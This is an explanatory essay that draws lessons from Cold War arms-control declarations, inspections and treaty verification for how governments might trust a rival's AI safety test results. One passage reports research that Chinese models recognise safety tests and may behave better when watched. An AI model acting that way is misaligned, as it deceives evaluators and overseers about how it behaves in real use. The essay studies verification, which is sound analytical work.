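# Lessons from arms control data exchanges for trusting a rival's AI test results

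## What a rival needs to know before believing a test result

In an arms control data exchange, rival states give each other technical facts about their weapons, such as how many missiles they have, where their test sites are, and how large a nuclear explosion was. The United States and the Soviet Union built up a series of these exchanges during the Cold War, while each suspected that the other would cheat if it could. The data was worth little until each government found ways to check it, at first with its own satellites and seismometers and later with instruments and experts on the other's territory.

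Suppose a government announces that a new AI model, built by one of its companies, has passed a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or break into the controls of a power grid. As in arms control, a rival government must decide how far to trust the announcement, even though the side making it has an interest in being believed and holds the model, the test equipment and the records. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge that no outsider has verified, however sincere it may be. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, includes evaluation results among the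 claims that states may want to verify, and says that developers' reports on themselves cannot replace outside oversight.

A government that receives such a report needs the answers to four questions:

1. Was the declared object the one tested?
2. Was the measurement sound?
3. Was the record left unaltered?
4. Were unfavourable results left out?

One bad answer about a test is enough to make the report useless to a rival. For example, if the testers used the wrong model, the rival learns nothing about the right one, even if the test was careful and the report accurate.

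### Terms from nuclear testing and from AI

The *host* is the state whose weapon, test site or AI model is under examination. The *monitor* is the rival that must decide whether to believe the result. A state can be both. The Soviet Union was the host for an explosion in Kazakhstan and the monitor for one in Nevada. A *declaration* is a host's formal statement of what it has or what it measured, such as a list of missile silos or the size of a planned explosion. *National technical means* are the monitor's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which it uses without the host's help. Negotiators could use this phrase to rely on spy satellites in a treaty without naming them.

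*Yield* is the energy released by a nuclear explosion. It is measured in kilotons, where one kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 15 kilotons, and the largest nuclear explosion in history, a Soviet test in October 1961, had a yield of about 50,000 kilotons.

Two treaties on nuclear testing matter most here. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, so a monitor has to judge how large an explosion was. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear test explosion, so a monitor has to judge whether there was one at all. The CTBT has not taken effect because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so.

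An *AI evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask the model several hundred virology questions, or give it a copy of a company's network to attack and count how often it breaks in. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and copy the model, so most leading American developers closely guard the weights of their best models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights, so anyone can test these *open-weight models*.

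*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and effort that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. Because results depend on it, a test can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model writes a working cyberattack, the evaluator knows that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions, too little time or no access to the software it needed. A host that wants a reassuring result can therefore get one by putting little effort into elicitation.

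### The same doubts in both fields

A rival first needs to know what was tested. An arms inspector cannot see whether a sealed canister holds a nuclear warhead or a dummy, and the host will not open it because the design is secret. With AI models, the uncertainty is over which version was tested. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave selected institutions access to its model Mythos and, as Dong recounts, opened it to the wider public only after adding guardrails. A monitor learns little about the unguarded version from a test of the guarded one, and from outside it may be unable to tell which one the evaluator used.

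A measurement can be doubtful even when everyone is honest. Analysts estimate the yield of a nuclear test from the ground shaking that distant seismometers record. The rock at the test site affects how strong that shaking is, so an analyst who assumes the wrong rock gets the wrong yield. This problem contributed to a long American dispute over whether Soviet tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore came to share the geology of their test sites as well as seismic data, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

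In AI, one source of error is a model's ability to recognise a test. The research lab Neo Research found this ability in Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). The DeepSeek model's written reasoning described its scenario as probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the evaluator still does not know how it behaves in ordinary use.

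A rival also needs to know that nobody has altered the record of the test. The CTBT's worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System, sends its readings to a data centre in Vienna, but local institutions operate the stations under contract, so a host could be tempted to alter the data in transit. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes two protections against this, a digital signature in the data flow from each station and tamper detectors on the equipment enclosures. The record of an AI evaluation is usually a set of computer files, and someone could delete bad answers from it with a text editor. Dong points out that developers can design systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise lists audit trails that are difficult to falsify, possibly with the help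 of cryptography, among the ways to check on developers.

A cryptographic *hash* is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and with a good formula nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same string. A host could publish the hash of a model's weights before a test and keep the weights secret. An inspector who later gained access to the weights could recompute the hash and check whether it matched the published one.

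A *digital signature* ties a message to its sender. The signer publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key, which the signer's computer combines with the hash of the message to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. But the signature protects the data only after it is signed. If someone muffles a seismometer, it sends false readings with a valid signature, which is why the tamper detectors are needed.

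Omission is harder to catch, because every result the monitor sees may be genuine. In December 1993 the US Department of Energy disclosed 204 underground nuclear tests that the government had carried out since 1963 and never announced. Anyone relying only on official announcements would have missed roughly a fifth of all American tests.

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 AI models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and in nine of those the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. For the remaining 13, the developers had presumably published something about safety,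 but no result that a reader could tie to the model. The companies may well have run tests in private, but an outside monitor can't distinguish a model that nobody tested from one that failed a private test.

American results have gaps too. The US government's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its safety reports, and Congress began to ask why in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* dates the stop to June, when administration officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. Yet NIST, the centre's parent institute, keeps an online list of notices on the centre's work, and it includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. A reader in Beijing could reasonably wonder how officials choose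 what to release.

### From the 1963 test-ban talks to 2026

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how to check for underground ones. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant seismometer. The United States wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites, by then about seven times a year. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits and regarded anything more as a cover for spying. So the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

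- 1963: The three powers sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- 1974: The United States and the Soviet Union sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It is the first time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that they agree to share data on their nuclear testing programmes.
- 1988: In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measures a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.
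- 1990: The two states ratify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, sixteen years after signing it.
- 1996: The CTBT opens for signature. It provides for the International Monitoring System.
- 2006 to 2017: North Korea declares six nuclear tests, and the monitoring system, still incomplete, detects all of them.
- 2023: Britain founds a government institute for testing advanced AI models. The United States announces one of its own in the same month, November.
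- 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva in May for their governments' first talks on AI. The channel does not survive the change of administration in Washington.
- 2025: Chinese universities and research institutes launch an AI safety network in February.
- 2026: After a summit in May, Beijing announces a new US-China dialogue on AI, which is to include the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

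### Who evaluates AI models

Governments have renamed several of these bodies, so documents only a year or two old may use different names.

The main government body that tests AI in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had its present name by November 2026. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include voluntary testing agreements with companies and unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses the systems of "adversaries" and searches them for backdoors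 and other covert behaviour. The same page gives it the job of helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, and a Chinese official would probably consider that when reading its assessment of a Chinese model.

CAISI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and ABC News reported in November that the center had no permanent head. It has no power to license a model or block its release. The government has other testers for secret work. Asia Society notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 for the risk that they could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons.

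Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It can test open-weight models without the developers' cooperation. When it tested the cyber capabilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. The institute also runs some tests jointly with the American centre.

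China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network whose founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, represents China abroad. At its workshop on evaluation in Shanghai in July 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Yao spoke of reproducible evaluations as a way to build trust, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

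The network does not test models itself, but several of its members do. One with a long record, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), started a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. The newsletter ChinAI covers the latest round in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The Chinese authorities have also begun to build a state-led benchmark, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires security assessments from developers of large language models. Asia Society expects the two governments to find it harder to name technical counterparts because the American body is an agency and the Chinese one is a network.

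## Theories of when an adversary's report can be believed

### What an unchecked report is worth

A report is informative only if its author would have written something else had the facts been different. If a government loses nothing by calling a dangerous AI model safe, it will call its models safe whether or not they are, and a rival will learn nothing from the announcement. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*. Most real reports are slightly more informative, because some officials are honest and leaks expose some lies.

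Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a report should change a monitor's estimate. In an invented example, a monitor thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's new model is dangerous. The rival reports a safe model as safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one as safe 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 would be safe, and 665 of those would get a "safe" report. So would 240 of the 300 dangerous ones. Of the 905 models reported safe, about 27% would therefore be dangerous, so a "safe" report lowers the monitor's estimate of the danger by only about three percentage points.

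Now suppose that checks on the test cut the 80% to 10%. Only 30 dangerous models would pass as safe, along with the same 665 safe ones, so the chance that a model with a "safe" report is dangerous falls to about 4%, even though the report's wording is the same.

The final estimate also depends on the starting one. A more suspicious official who begins at 60% would end at about 56% after the unchecked report and 14% after the checked one. Two officials can therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI observes that states, like people, tend to use evidence to reinforce the attitudes they already have, so real officials may be further apart than the formula implies.

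### Why an honest host may refuse inspection

Even an honest host often doesn't welcome checks that would make its report much more credible, because the access that reassures the monitor also exposes the host (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

The two political scientists built a mathematical model of a host that might arm in secret and a monitor that watches it. In each round the host can make an attempt at arming, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is visible to everyone. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out a factor that discounts future rounds, the monitor can deter cheating if

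[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

*S* is the two states' combined savings from a deal, which is the most the monitor can offer as a reward and then take away. *G* is the host's gain from being newly armed, compared with its position after punishment. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain minus the cost. With invented values of *λ* = 10%, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, the monitor must catch at least 22% of unfinished attempts. If *G* doubles to 80, the monitor must catch at least 67%.

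Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They call the maximum the security requirement. With more access than that, the monitor would learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, there would be no maximum, and the two states could make a deal however tempting it was to cheat.

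The model is about limits on weapons, but the same reasoning applies to a test result, with a false report in place of the secret attempt. A host that keeps other secrets in the same laboratory may turn away inspectors who could confirm that its report is true.

Something similar happened in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed to enter presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes and also guarded Saddam's life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence that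 it still had weapons to hide. In terms of the earlier example, they assumed that a guilty host would obstruct far more often than an innocent one, but an innocent host in Iraq's position also had strong reasons to obstruct.

Coe and Vaynman predict that states will agree to limit weapons without inspections if outsiders can see enough to check compliance, and with inspections if these would reveal little else. They expect no agreement in other cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Britain opposed the inspections this would have required, partly because they would have revealed its dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

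The theory would be weakened if states regularly failed to agree on weapons that are easy to monitor from outside, or opened their most sensitive sites to rivals. The cases offered in support show neither pattern, but the theory's proponents chose those cases and judged the danger of inspections largely by what leaders believed at the time. Those beliefs can change quickly, even when the secrets at risk do not. In the talks that led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, the Soviet leadership dropped its opposition to inspections after concluding that its generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence, although the factories held much the same secrets as before. To test the theory fairly, a researcher would have to measure the danger before knowing whether the negotiators succeeded.

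### Missile silos and fermenters

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, later studied why some technologies are harder to monitor safely than others. They separate two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how much an inspector needs to see. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else the inspector would see.

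*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay that applies these theories to AI, repeats their contrast between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large and fixed, and a monitor can photograph them from space. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none: warships |
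| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive but tolerable inspections: nuclear materials | Hardly any agreements: modern biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons |

A military technology can become easier to distinguish from its civilian counterpart over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect sites used for either purpose, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known launch centres. The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles having become easier to recognise. Both developments happened within the same few years, so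 it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

A well-verified ban on a technology in the bottom right box of Vaynman and Volpe's table would count against their theory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, so it is not a counterexample. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is harder to reconcile with the theory, because international inspectors visit chemical plants, which are widespread and have equipment that can serve civilian or military purposes. Vaynman and Volpe place chemical technology among those with few uses because chemical weapons had a narrow military role. But biological weapons also had a narrow role, and Vaynman and Volpe place modern biotechnology on the other side of the table. If the two technologies were classified the same way, either the chemical treaty would be a counterexample or the theory would not explain the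 biological treaty's failure.

Daley also points out that the talks on inspections for the biological treaty failed partly over ordinary political disputes, including export controls.

### How many inspections are enough

Nancy Gallagher, who has studied the nuclear test-ban talks since the 1980s, gives politics a much larger role. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019), she argues that how much verification a government thinks it needs depends on its political beliefs, such as what it thinks nuclear weapons are for and how it expects other states to behave. In the early 1960s, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin and their circle considered monitoring "adequate" if it could deter a militarily significant violation or reveal it in time to prevent harm. Officials in the Reagan administration, by contrast, saw Soviet leaders as aggressive and untrustworthy. They resemble the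 second official in the example above, who needs stronger evidence to reach the same confidence.

Daley uses the dispute over inspections in the 1963 talks to illustrate her argument. Both sides changed their numbers several times between 1960 and 1963:

- August 1960: The United States suggests 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union proposes three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.
- November 1961: Moscow withdraws its offer and says that the West only wants to send in "NATO spies".
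- December 1962: The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepts what he takes to be an American offer of two to four, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts. President Kennedy replies that his negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten, already a reduction from between 12 and 20.
- February 1963: Washington asks for seven. Moscow says that it might agree to two or three.
- April 1963: The press reports a British and American offer of about 30 inspections spread over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).
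- July 1963: Khrushchev refuses all inspections.

American officials defended their inspection quota on technical rather than political grounds. In an Eisenhower-era statement, kept in ICAAD's online archive, they insisted that any quota must rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities". The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the government's 1963 view that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, and that seven inspections a year were necessary to guard against them.

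As an invented example, suppose seismologists record 70 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that they cannot identify, and five are secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 20% chance of finding at least one test in three visits and a 42% chance in seven. Real inspectors would use clues and do better. But even if the figures were exact, someone would have to decide whether a 20% risk of exposure was enough to deter Soviet leaders, and whether a few small hidden tests would matter.

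Better seismology may explain some of the fall in the American number. In March 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate that the United States could now rely on stations outside the Soviet Union to detect underground explosions there, according to a United Nations record of the Geneva talks. The Soviet number is harder to explain technically, because it went from three to none, back to two or three, and then to none again within three years. Neither seismology nor the secrets at Soviet bases changed back and forth like that. This favours Gallagher's account, and it also suggests that the danger of exposure, on which Coe and Vaynman rely, was not Khrushchev's only concern.

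In her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) concluded that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want an accord and think workable checks will not cost too much. Opponents of an accord make the technical difficulties worse to block it. If she is right, better measurements alone will not win them over. It would count against her conclusion if opponents regularly dropped their objections once the measurement problem was solved.

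Her history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later testing talks, similarly describes how opponents of a ban misrepresented uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw. Even a conservative critic of arms control can treat the adequacy of verification as a matter of judgment. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* defines "effective" verification partly by the other side's past compliance and how hard it would be to respond to cheating.

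Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks' objections are credible only because the states to be inspected refuse the access that would address them. The INF Treaty fits this argument, since the Reagan administration accepted it once the negotiators had designed tolerable inspections, but the same administration's position on a test ban does not fit.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. This supports Gallagher only weakly, because Wan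 and colleagues chose the weights behind the scores, and a sample of agreements can't show why other negotiations failed. Vaynman and Volpe would also expect the biological treaty's low score.

Some critics think no amount of verification would help. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. This objection is weaker against sharing test results, because a host can let a rival check a result and still keep the weapon or the AI model.

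### What better instruments can change

Better technology can ease the trade-off between reassurance and exposure in two ways. It can let the monitor see more from outside, as satellites did, so that the monitor needs less help from the host. It can also allow inspections that reveal less. For the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at a single missile factory and devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. Information barriers apply the same idea to secret objects by displaying only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

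Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would see everything and report only whether the host had complied. But both sides would have to trust that party, and a host has good reason to hesitate because the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

Daley warns that better analysis can also make narrow data more revealing. An analyst can combine innocuous compliance records with satellite images and data on electricity use, and can reanalyze stored records years later with more powerful software. The host therefore has to consider what a rival might learn from the data in the future as well as today.

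The 1963 talks had their own technical solution in automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". Soviet and American scientists endorsed them in September 1962 as a way to monitor a test ban, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he found this encouraging. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that the boxes could not replace inspections because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes. Kennedy told Khrushchev that American scientists would need many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned.

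## The record of declarations checked by satellites and inspections

While negotiators argued over inspections for a test ban, satellites were making another kind of agreement possible. By the early 1970s, each superpower could photograph the other's missile silos from orbit, so a government that gave a false number of silos risked being caught. Over the next two decades, the two sides built on this ability to check each other and came to declare what missiles they had, where they were, and how long and heavy they were.

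### How a declaration becomes checkable

A statement such as "we have roughly 1,400 long-range missiles" is hard to refute. A monitor that finds 900 can suppose that the others are out of sight, and one that finds 1,450 may have counted some twice. American and Soviet treaties gradually made such statements checkable:

1. The host counts its weapons by category and, in later treaties, by site.
2. Both sides agree on counting rules based on what a monitor can see. Under SALT II, for example, if one launcher of a given type had ever fired a missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher.
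3. Each side promises not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or to hide weapons from them.
4. The host reports changes, so that an old list cannot excuse a new discrepancy.
5. Inspectors visit sites of their own choosing, with too little warning for the host to rearrange them.

More precise declarations are harder to lie in. Suppose a host lists 30 missiles at a base and none at the depot down the road. One photograph of a missile at the depot contradicts the list, even if the monitor doesn't know how many missiles the host has in total. To sustain a false list, the host must keep activity at its bases, on its trains and in its factories consistent with the list for years, without knowing where the monitor will look next.

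### Counting silos under SALT

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, a five-year agreement signed in 1972 that froze the number of missile launchers. It capped land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union (NATO, 1973). Article V, reprinted in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, left each side to check the other with its own national technical means. SALT I involved hardly any declarations. Soviet negotiators were so reluctant to discuss their own forces that they worked from American figures.

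The first disputes were about objects whose purpose could not be determined from satellite images. In 1973, American analysts noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. Soviet officials said the silos were for launch control. The two sides discussed them in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for compliance questions, and the United States closed the matter in 1977. In *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the Heritage Foundation argued that Soviet negotiators had deliberately created such ambiguities by leaving terms undefined where their weapons plans required it. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the commission had settled most disputes to both sides' satisfaction until the Reagan administration stopped using it properly.

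SALT II, which the two presidents signed in June 1979, came with an agreed data base. When the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semyonov handed over his government's numbers, he remarked that this had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the figures as of November 1978: 1,398 Soviet and 1,054 American land-based launchers, 950 Soviet and 656 American submarine launchers, and 156 Soviet and 574 American heavy bombers.

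By the day of signing, the number of Soviet land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles had risen from 576 to 608, while the total was still 1,398. An American analyst could therefore check whether satellite photographs showed conversion work at about 32 silos. The Soviet figure of 950 submarine launchers was exactly the maximum that SALT I had allowed. American intelligence had already counted most of these weapons, so the data base was useful mainly because it committed Moscow to a number. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that American counts had sometimes underestimated how fast the Soviet Union was deploying weapons.

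*SALT II* (1979) shows how much effort its negotiators put into making weapons recognisable from above. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft of the same make as one of its bombers, and agreed to make them visibly different within six months of the treaty taking effect. Because single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles stood in similar silos at the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk missile fields, the negotiators counted every launcher there as a multiple-warhead launcher.

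Mobile missiles were harder to count than silos because satellite photographs could not rule out missiles hidden in a forest. One senator's list of alleged violations, which the CIA kept on file, included the secret deployment of 100 to 200 mobile SS-16 missiles at the Plesetsk test range. The Reagan administration called this a probable violation but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous.

SALT II never took effect, because the Senate did not ratify it. Krass notes in *Verification* (1985) that President Reagan nonetheless promised to observe it as long as the Soviet Union did. That promise lasted until May 1986.

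### The INF Treaty's data exchange

For the INF Treaty of December 1987, each government listed its missiles and launchers by type and site, with the dimensions and weight of each type. The Soviet list contained 826 intermediate-range missiles, 470 of them deployed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Including the shorter-range missiles the treaty also banned, the Soviet total at signing was 1,836 and the American total was 859.

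American agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each, the Soviet Union had. CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), a declassified file, includes a report on the dispute from the New York City Tribune, a conservative newspaper. In 1987 analysts at the CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600 missiles. After Moscow declared 650, these analysts raised their estimate to 700. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept its estimate of 1,000 to 1,200 because it assumed that every launcher had at least one reload missile. NATO (1981) had already reported evidence of one reload per launcher.

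The table compares Western estimates with what the Soviet Union had destroyed by May 1991, as listed in Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005). The Pentagon's launcher figure comes from Reason's *Trust But Verify*, and the last three estimates appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* when the treaty was signed.

| Soviet weapon | Western estimate | Destroyed by May 1991 |
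|---|---|---|
| SS-20 missiles | 550–600 (CIA and State Department); 1,000–1,200 (Defense Intelligence Agency) | 654 |
| SS-20 launchers | 441 | 509 |
| SS-4 missiles | 112 | 149 |
| SS-12 missiles | 110–120 | 718 |
| SS-23 missiles | 20 | 239 |

Some of these gaps have an innocent explanation. The newspaper's figures probably left out reloads and missiles in storage, and the Pentagon's may have left out spare launchers. The Soviet Union had to destroy whatever it declared, so a government that wanted to keep missiles and knew roughly what the CIA estimated would have had no reason to declare more than 600 SS-20s. The declared figure of 650 is therefore some evidence of Soviet honesty. It did not disprove the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate, and Senator Jesse Helms accused the Soviet Union of hiding up to 300 SS-20s. No evidence of such a force has emerged since.

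Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation, admitted that inspectors could not guarantee that no missile was hidden in the Soviet Union. Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time would offer hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American territory. But he argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, and so could not keep them militarily useful.

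Inspectors began to check the lists in July 1988. A team flew to an entry point and named the site it wanted to see only after arriving. The host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites in 60 days. The two sides' inspectors together recorded 7,681 treaty-limited items.

Inspectors also checked the technical data. An American team visited six sites where the Soviet Union was to destroy missiles, randomly picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of related equipment of each type, and measured them. Inspectors later used these measurements to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones and to rule out storage spaces too small to hold a banned item. Without this check, the host could have given false dimensions and kept banned missiles in spaces that inspectors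 had no right to enter.

### Violations and their military weight

In March 1993 the American government sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance that listed six violations of the INF Treaty. Inspectors had found two SS-12 missiles at a base from which the Soviet Union should already have removed them. Soviet crews had parked some SS-20s just outside the boundaries of two destruction sites. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials had stopped American inspectors from X-raying missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory. The other three violations concerned errors in the original data, unannounced movements of training launchers, and nearly 200 prohibited journeys by missiles on their launchers. The Soviet Union had itself reported those journeys to the United States.

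David Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, considers none of the six violations militarily significant and attributes most of them to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. He applies Nitze's test of effective verification, which, like Schelling and Halperin's, is whether the monitor would detect a militarily significant violation in time. He weighs the six violations against the destruction of 1,846 Soviet missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times the 856 warheads removed on the American side. He was not neutral, since he had helped draft the Senate's demand for the report and was angry that it gave violations twenty times as much space as compliance, but the numbers support his view of these six cases.

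The undeclared SS-23s are more troubling. In early 1990, a few months after the deadline for destroying all Soviet missiles of this type, East Germany announced that it was scrapping some of its own. The United States had not known East Germany had any. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. They made up less than 4% of all the Soviet-made missiles in the banned classes but 23% of the SS-23s.

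The US government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. Hafemeister notes that the treaty required each party to destroy "its" missiles, and that the American negotiators had not asked about missiles shared with allies, partly to avoid discussing West Germany's American-made Pershings. By 1990 the Soviet Union was also losing control of those allies, so the missiles posed little danger. They were still a monitoring failure, because the United States learned of them from a public announcement after hundreds of inspections and years of satellite photography.

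The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001. Russia later tested and deployed a cruise missile, the 9M729, which the United States said could fly farther than the treaty allowed. Russia denied this, and the two governments had no agreed way to measure the range. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*).

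### Counting warheads under START

START I (1991) and New START (2010) applied the same methods to long-range weapons. START I counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads declared for its type, and inspectors could look under the nose cone to check that a missile did not carry more. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and they chose one missile to examine. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design but not their number.

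New START allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. Suppose one missile in five carried one more warhead than declared. A single inspection would have a 20% chance of finding such a missile, and ten independent inspections would have an 89% chance of finding at least one, even though inspectors would have looked at only ten of several hundred missiles.

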